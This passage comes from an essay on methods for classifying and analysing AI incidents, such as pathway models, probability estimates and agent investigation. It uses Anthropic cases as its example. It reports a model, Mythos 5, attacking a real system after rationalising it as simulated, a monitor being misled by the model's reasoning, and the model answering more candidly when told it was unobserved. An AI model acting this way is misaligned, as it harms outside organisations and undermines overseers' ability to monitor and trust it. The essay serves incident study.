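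### Several labels and separate questions

The easiest fix is to let an incident have more than one label, as Li and colleagues did for court cases that involved both hallucination and improper use. A coder could record the Anthropic incidents under configuration, monitoring and model behaviour. This needs no information beyond a public report. But many conditions were necessary for each incident, so coders must decide when to stop adding labels. The labels also do not show how the causes are related. A case in which bad monitoring let a model's reckless behaviour continue would get the same labels as one in which the monitoring and the behaviour were unrelated.

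With facets, most coders would probably agree on timing here, even if they disagreed about entity and intent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Ze Shen Chin, 2025) describes risks along several dimensions, including intent, entity and competency. A competency facet would help with the Anthropic case, because the models were good at getting into systems but bad at judging where they were. Each extra facet needs a definition, training for coders and evidence that public reports often lack. An entity facet that allows only one answer would still force coders to choose between the human and the AI. Coders could avoid this by answering the questions separately for each contributing condition, but that would multiply the work by the number of conditions.

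### Mapping the path to harm

Chin also maps catastrophic risks step by step from an initial hazard to the final harm. A pathway model keeps the order of the causes, so it can show where someone could have interrupted them. Applied to the Anthropic incidents, it might look like this:

| Step | What could have interrupted it |
|---|---|
| The test environment has an open connection | Checking every route to the internet before the test |
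| The prompt says there is no internet access and sets no limits | Listing which systems are in scope |
| The model searches beyond its intended target and finds a real system | Blocking outside traffic |
| The model explains away signs that the system is real | Training against biased reasoning |
| The model attacks | Classifiers that block harmful actions |
| The attack continues for hours | Live monitoring with the power to stop a run |

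Nobody has to decide which row of the table contains the real cause, but whoever draws it needs a detailed account of the sequence and still has to choose where to begin. This one starts with the open connection and leaves out the earlier decision about training, which would add a second path that joins at the fourth row. Structural risks are even harder to draw, because their causes can feed back into each other.

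In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues add estimates of likelihood and severity to such pathways, following methods from nuclear power and aerospace. In its simplest form, the probability of a breach in one test run is

P(breach) = P(open) × P(real | open) × P(attack | real) × P(not stopped | attack)

Each term is the probability of a step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose one run in 1,000 has an open connection, the model finds a real system in 10% of those runs and attacks it half the time, and nobody stops the attacks. The company should then expect five breaches in every 100,000 runs. Training that halves the model's willingness to attack would reduce this to 2.5, and a monitor that stops 90% of attacks would reduce it to 0.5. On these invented figures, the company would gain more from the monitor than from the training,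 whichever step one calls the cause.

The calculation can go badly wrong if the steps influence each other. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Suppose the monitor in the example stops 90% of ordinary attacks but only 10% of attacks in which the model makes such claims, and the two types are equally common. The company should then expect 2.5 breaches, five times as many as the simple calculation gives.

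Real figures for the individual steps are scarce. Anthropic's July review found a breach in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But the 141,006 were runs in which the company thought Claude could have obtained internet access, not runs in which it knew the connection was open, so the rate can't be used as any single term in the formula. The review also missed some transcripts, among which Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. An assessor would have to fill the gaps with expert estimates and record the assumptions behind them, which takes far longer than choosing a label.

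### Investigating what an agent did

Pathway models mostly describe risks that have not happened yet. For incidents that have already happened, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose a method in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). They divide contributing factors into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as a prompt injection) and cognitive factors (such as misunderstanding a request). An investigator can record all three for the same incident. In the Mythos 5 incident, the system factors would include the missing training exercises, and the contextual factors would include the open connection and the false statement in the prompt. The main cognitive factor would be that the model misread its surroundings.

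Ezell and colleagues say that investigators need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools to identify these factors. Public incident databases rarely have any of this. Developers would have to keep the records and provide them on request, although the records may contain private conversations, commercial secrets or details that help attackers.

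Anthropic's investigation shows how much work this can take. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first stage had flagged. It published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, but said in July that it could not yet release the others because it had to protect the affected organisations. Casar objected that without the logs, nobody outside the company could test its claim that its usual safeguards would have stopped the attacks. Anthropic has since given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. This allows an outside investigator to check the company's account without Anthropic making the records public, but few incidents will justify the expense.

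Full records might still leave the cognitive factor uncertain. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, its answers were inconsistent, and it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when they told it no outside observer would see the reply. Anthropic writes that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its reasoning.
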